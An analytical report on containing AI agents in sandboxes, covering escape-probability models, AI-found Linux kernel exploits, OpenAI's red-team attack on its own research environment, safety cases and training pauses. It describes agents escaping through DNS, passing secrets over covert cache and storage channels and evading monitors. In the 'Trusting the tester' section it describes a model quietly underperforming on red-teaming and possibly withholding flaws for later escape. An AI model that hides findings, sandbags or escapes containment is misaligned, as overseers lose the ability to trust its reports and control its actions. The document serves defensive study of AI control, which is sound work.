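If the operator has fixed 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds three has a 27% chance of getting out, and one who finds ten has a 65% chance. To keep the chance below 5% for an attacker who finds ten, the operator would have to fix about 99.5% of the flaws. These inputs are invented, and the table shows the results under other assumptions.

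| Situation | Share of the attacker's finds that no longer work | Chance of escape with 3 finds | Chance of escape with 10 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator has fixed 90 of 100 flaws | 90% | 27% | 65% |
| The operator has fixed 99 of 100 flaws | 99% | 3% | 10% |
| 90 fixed, and both sides search with the same AI model | 98% | 6% | 18% |
| 90 found, but only 60 fixes installed | 60% | 78% | 99% |
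| 90 fixed, then an update adds 20 new flaws | 75% | 58% | 94% |
| 90 fixed, but the attacker's stronger model can find 200 flaws | 45% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

An operator can prepare fairly well for a model it already has by running that model against the sandbox first, because the model will tend to find the same flaws if it later looks for a way out. The operator can't do this with a model that nobody has trained yet. A stronger model may find flaws that the old one could not, in which case the operator's earlier work covers a smaller share of what the new model can find.

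Updates add new flaws, which keeps the total from reaching zero. If updates add five flaws a month and the operator fixes 10% of the outstanding ones each month, the total settles at about 50, where fixes match additions. If an AI raised that share to 50%, the total would settle at about ten. To remove the last few, the operator would have to stop changing the software, which is practical for a small hypervisor but not for a large research network.

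The formula assumes that any single flaw is enough to escape, which is often too pessimistic. In the last Trail of Bits escape, the agent had to combine four flaws. If an escape takes any two working flaws, an attacker who finds ten flaws has a 26% chance of escaping the first sandbox in the table, instead of 65%.

### Do flaws run out?

Long before AI could find software flaws, security researchers were debating whether fixing them leaves noticeably fewer to find. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla searched public records for signs that people discover flaws in a program more slowly as earlier ones are fixed. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant over long periods. If so many flaws remain that the rate does stay constant, fixing one hardly hinders an attacker, who would probably have found a different one. But publishing the flaw shows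 attackers how to get into systems whose owners have not installed the fix.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by separating old code from new. They followed OpenBSD through fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version. The rate of reports of these old flaws showed a statistically significant decline, but the decline was slow, and the median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

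Flaws in unchanged code seem to run out, at least for people who search with the methods of the day. But the 27-year-old flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for most of the period that study covered, and experts missed it for two more decades. A falling number of reports can mean few flaws are left, but it can also mean the searchers have lost interest or found everything their methods can reveal.

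OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel suggests that a better model can find many more flaws. In June 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.5-Cyber to produce just over 24 exploits that give an ordinary user administrator access, according to *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (The Indian Express, 2026). In mid-October, a newer model exploited 948 separate flaws of this kind in a single run. The two efforts may also have differed in budget and method, so the model's skill may not explain the whole fortyfold increase. But an operator who had fixed every flaw OpenAI exploited in June would have fixed only about 3% as many as the newer model exploited in October.

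OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the October run as a series of stages, each with its own agents. Scout agents first picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, which left about 7% of the code. Analyst agents reported 2,308 possible flaws in this code within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw in a virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. Another group wrote exploits for the most promising flaws, with a Linux desktop's standard protections switched on. The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw.

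In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to both them and the outside experts they consulted, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). This weakens the argument that agents would only vary documented methods. Many of the 948 flaws may be out of reach from inside a well-configured container, and becoming an administrator is not the same as escaping it. Still, every container on a Linux host depends on the Linux kernel.

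By contrast, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl. Curl is far smaller than the Linux kernel and exceptionally well audited, so it may have few flaws left that current models can find. An operator has a much better chance of reaching that point with a small, stable component than with a whole operating system.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

Ten days after the Linux run began, when OpenAI had finished its scan and manual analysis, kernel developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version. Another 43 had fixes waiting, and 299 were being reported and discussed in public, Help Net Security reports. An attacker who found one of the 948 at random that day would have had about a 94% chance of finding one not yet fixed in the main version. OpenAI's security researchers check every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending a report, and volunteers and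 company engineers then have to review the change. AI agents can write patches quickly, but the people who accept them can't review hundreds at once.

A fix in the source code also protects a machine only once it is installed there. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression library, to run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The corrected releases came out on 21 October. The next day, according to Diario TI, researchers at the security company Imperva reported that they had exploited the flaw in an outdated version of Node.js, a program that runs many web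 services. Versions of Node.js that are no longer supported will never get the fix.

The costs don't clearly favour either side. An attacker needs only one or a few exploits, while defenders must pay for the whole search and the repairs. But a single fix can protect everyone who installs it, and large companies can pay for searches that benefit all users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects wider access to capable models to help defenders overall. According to the same article, OpenAI says open-weight models with hacking skills are only a few months behind its own, so defenders have only a few months to use their lead.

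Anthropic tried to use such a lead through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. So far, the results show many more vulnerabilities found than fixed. The organisations that Epoch AI followed published far more serious vulnerabilities in April and May than before, but maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities the model had found when Anthropic announced the programme. The lead lasted only about five months, until GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits.

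Reports have also increased outside these organisations. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, The Indian Express reports. Such counts give d in the formula only if every disclosed flaw also has an installed fix. They don't give N, so they can't show how much safer the software has become.

### OpenAI's attack on its own containment

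After an agent got out through DNS on 20 September, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and had its strongest models attack the research environment. It published the results on 23 October. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that the attacking agents worked in cooperating teams on purpose-built copies of the infrastructure and used hundreds of billions of tokens. They tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes.

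OpenAI made the tests easier for the attackers than a real escape would be. It gave them the source code, details of the configuration, and documents describing possible vulnerabilities. In some tests, it also assumed that the inner protections had already failed. In those tests, the agent began outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host, and had to reach the internet from there.

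The agents found zero-days and misconfigurations. They combined flaws to escape from virtual machines and moved between internal systems. OpenAI had deliberately kept the services with outside connections, and almost all of these turned out to have vulnerabilities.

Agents in separate sandboxes also exchanged test secrets through shared hardware and software, including the processor's cache, storage, competition for processor time, and a store of security certificates. Tom's Hardware notes that in most of these tests OpenAI had told the agents which channel to use or how to use it, and that most of the channels were slow. The tests show that such channels exist in OpenAI's systems, but not that agents would readily discover them.

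The most reassuring finding is that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to an OpenAI statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. There may still be routes that are difficult to exploit, or that are easy to exploit but that monitors could detect. An agent with enough time might use a difficult route. A detectable route is safe only if the monitors work and somebody ends the run promptly, and in September staff took two and a half hours to end the run.

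METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One weakness would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI told both organisations that it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this. The review covered an earlier state of the system, so it does not contradict the October result, but the claim about concealment still depends on monitors that had serious gaps earlier that year and on OpenAI's own testing of them.

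Diario TI reported that the agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. This suggests that OpenAI was running out of flaws these models could find, much as reports of old flaws in OpenBSD declined. But OpenAI expects future models to discover vulnerabilities that are unknown today. It has applied patches, tightened its network rules, and reserved computing power to repeat the tests continually. In November, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

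### Trusting the tester

An operator who uses AI to test containment depends on the AI to report what it finds. OpenAI needed its strongest models for this work because weaker ones would have missed flaws. But developers know least about how their newest models behave, and one of these models may later have to stay inside the environment it tested. It could report most of the flaws it finds and withhold one so that it could escape later.

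*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A model could do this without planning to escape, for example because training has made it reluctant to write exploits. Either way, the sandbox looks safer to its operator than it is. When GPT-5.2 openly refused to break out of a container, its testers at least knew that they had not measured its ability.

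The operator can check a reported flaw by running the exploit, but has no similar way to check a report that no flaws remain. Even sincere reports need checking. In an early run of OpenAI's Linux project, agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to test.

Finding no flaws in a sandbox is weaker evidence that it is secure if the tester might hide what it finds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a sandbox has a serious flaw, and a tester would find it 90% of the time. If an honest tester reports nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 9%. If there is a 20% chance that the tester would hide a flaw it found, the chance falls only to about 22%.

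Planting flaws gives the operator a partial check. If a model reports 19 of 20 planted flaws, it would probably find and report others like them. But models can sometimes recognise planted flaws because they have memorised the original code, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests. A deceptive model could then report the planted flaws and leave out the rest.

Developers can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing the results of testers that work separately. If one finds 60 flaws, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two testers have found 80 different flaws, which leaves about 20. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that the testers' searches are independent. If the testers were two copies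 of one model, 45 flaws might appear on both lists. The estimate would then be 67, with only about two left to find, even if the true total were still 100.

Testers should therefore differ as much as possible. OpenAI announced on 2 November that, for its next round, it is bringing in researchers from the security company Cathedral, who will use OpenAI's models to attack its systems. The outside researchers may think of attacks that OpenAI's staff would not, but any flaws the models miss or withhold could still go unreported. A model from another developer would be a more independent tester, although OpenAI would have to show a competitor's system how its defences work. An older model would be easier to trust, but the Linux results suggest that it might miss most of what a new one can find.

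### What a clean test proves

Suppose none of these problems arises, and capable, honest agents try to escape 300 times and always fail. If each attempt had probability p of succeeding, the probability of 300 independent failures would be (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is just under 1%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the escape rate is no higher than about 1% per attempt. For any large number n of attempts without an escape, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

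A limit of 1% gives a large developer little assurance. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would lead to about 100 escapes. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million attempts without an escape. Each attempt may take a capable agent many hours, and if the sandbox changes in the meantime, the earlier attempts may no longer count.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 runs fall into 30 groups of ten, and the agents in each group try much the same thing, the limit is closer to 10%. In real use, one agent may also pass a working exploit to the next, whose chance of success may then be close to 100% rather than 1%.

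Repeated attempts by one attacker, however many, can't show that a sandbox would hold against a stronger one. A thousand failures by the June model would have been little evidence about the October model's chances against the Linux kernel. An operator can partly compensate by giving testers help that the confined agent won't have, such as source code or a starting point outside the sandbox, as OpenAI did. If the testers still fail, the sandbox may hold against a somewhat better agent without that help. But nobody knows how many months of AI progress such help is equivalent to.

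People also design the tests, so the tests may miss whatever the designers didn't think of. Marchand and colleagues learned only from their models that the sandboxes they had built had four unintended ways out. Testing is best at proving that flaws exist. To claim that none are left, an operator would need a formal proof, and such proofs currently cover only small components under stated assumptions.

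### Safety cases

Since testing can't prove that a containment system has no flaws, a developer has to make a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the method to the most advanced models, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

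A safety case for containment could claim that the agent is no better at attacking than the testers were, that the testers failed often enough to put a limit on the escape rate, that a monitor would notice most attempts, and that staff could end a run before it did serious harm. Writing the argument down makes it easier to see which claims lack evidence. The first claim is especially unreliable during training because the agent's skills can grow mid-run.

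OpenAI set out its approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, while its training was paused. It said developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

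OpenAI recommends that developers test their defences with copies of the model saved during the training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company says developers should first analyse whether this is safe, then use the copies to repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and every service a model could touch. The testers stay about as skilled as the agent as it improves in training, but they also share its faults, including any tendency to hold back.

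Other recommendations concern evidence and training. Developers should keep records of the agents' activity in storage that nobody can overwrite. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and stop training if it does so too often. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers should also avoid rewarding models for exploiting their test environments, since it is better to keep an agent from having a reason to escape than to deal with an attempt later.

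IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that training would need the agreement of several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. But that rule would not have stopped the September run, because a staff member had acknowledged the alert.

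These people all work for the company that wants to train the model. A veto gives a worried manager real power, but a safety case can convince everyone involved if they share the same assumptions. The recommendations also cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by staff or customers. In November, OpenAI extended the principle by requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. By November, OpenAI also required approved safety cases for agent jobs registered with its stop control, Control Room.

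### The "Critical" threshold

Developers also use capability thresholds to decide when they need stronger safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new ways of causing such harm, it also requires them during development. In cybersecurity, the Critical level includes a model that can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help.

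The difference that matters for containment is that the rules for Critical models apply before release. If a developer waited until release to secure such a model, it would already have spent months inside the company's network while its training was incomplete and its behaviour uncertain.

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that future models could reach the lower of the two levels, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. By 7 August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might be Critical. It then began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and its strictest security for all work with Astra or with models specialised in hacking.

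The threshold came too late for the July break-in. A different internal model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of that attack, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only afterwards. A threshold also depends on someone measuring the model's skill in time, and a model that holds back on exploit tasks could appear below it. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, which reduces the danger of a late decision.

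### What a pause can buy

OpenAI slowed its work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. In August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold. The September pause lasted 11 days. Later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

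On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any security incident. OpenAI's September pause, by contrast, was a response to an escape.

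In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and a delay at one company does not stop the others.

That estimate is about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and a short delay could still leave Anthropic with better containment when they do. How much better depends on how many repairs can be made during the delay. Linux developers fixed 61 of OpenAI's 948 flaws in the first ten days. At that pace, they would fix about 256 in six weeks and all of them in about five months. A company can change its own network rules much faster than it can get fixes into Linux. OpenAI tested its research environment, repaired what it found and restarted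 training in 11 days. Six weeks could therefore be very useful for correcting setup errors and removing shared services, but too short to fix all the flaws in the underlying software.

A company that pauses alone also risks losing ground to its competitors. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed common standards under which every developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before its models crossed an agreed limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI justified the standards partly by the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what their models do.

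OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also an overall measure, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to find and exploit flaws. The other evaluations would have to test that ability directly.
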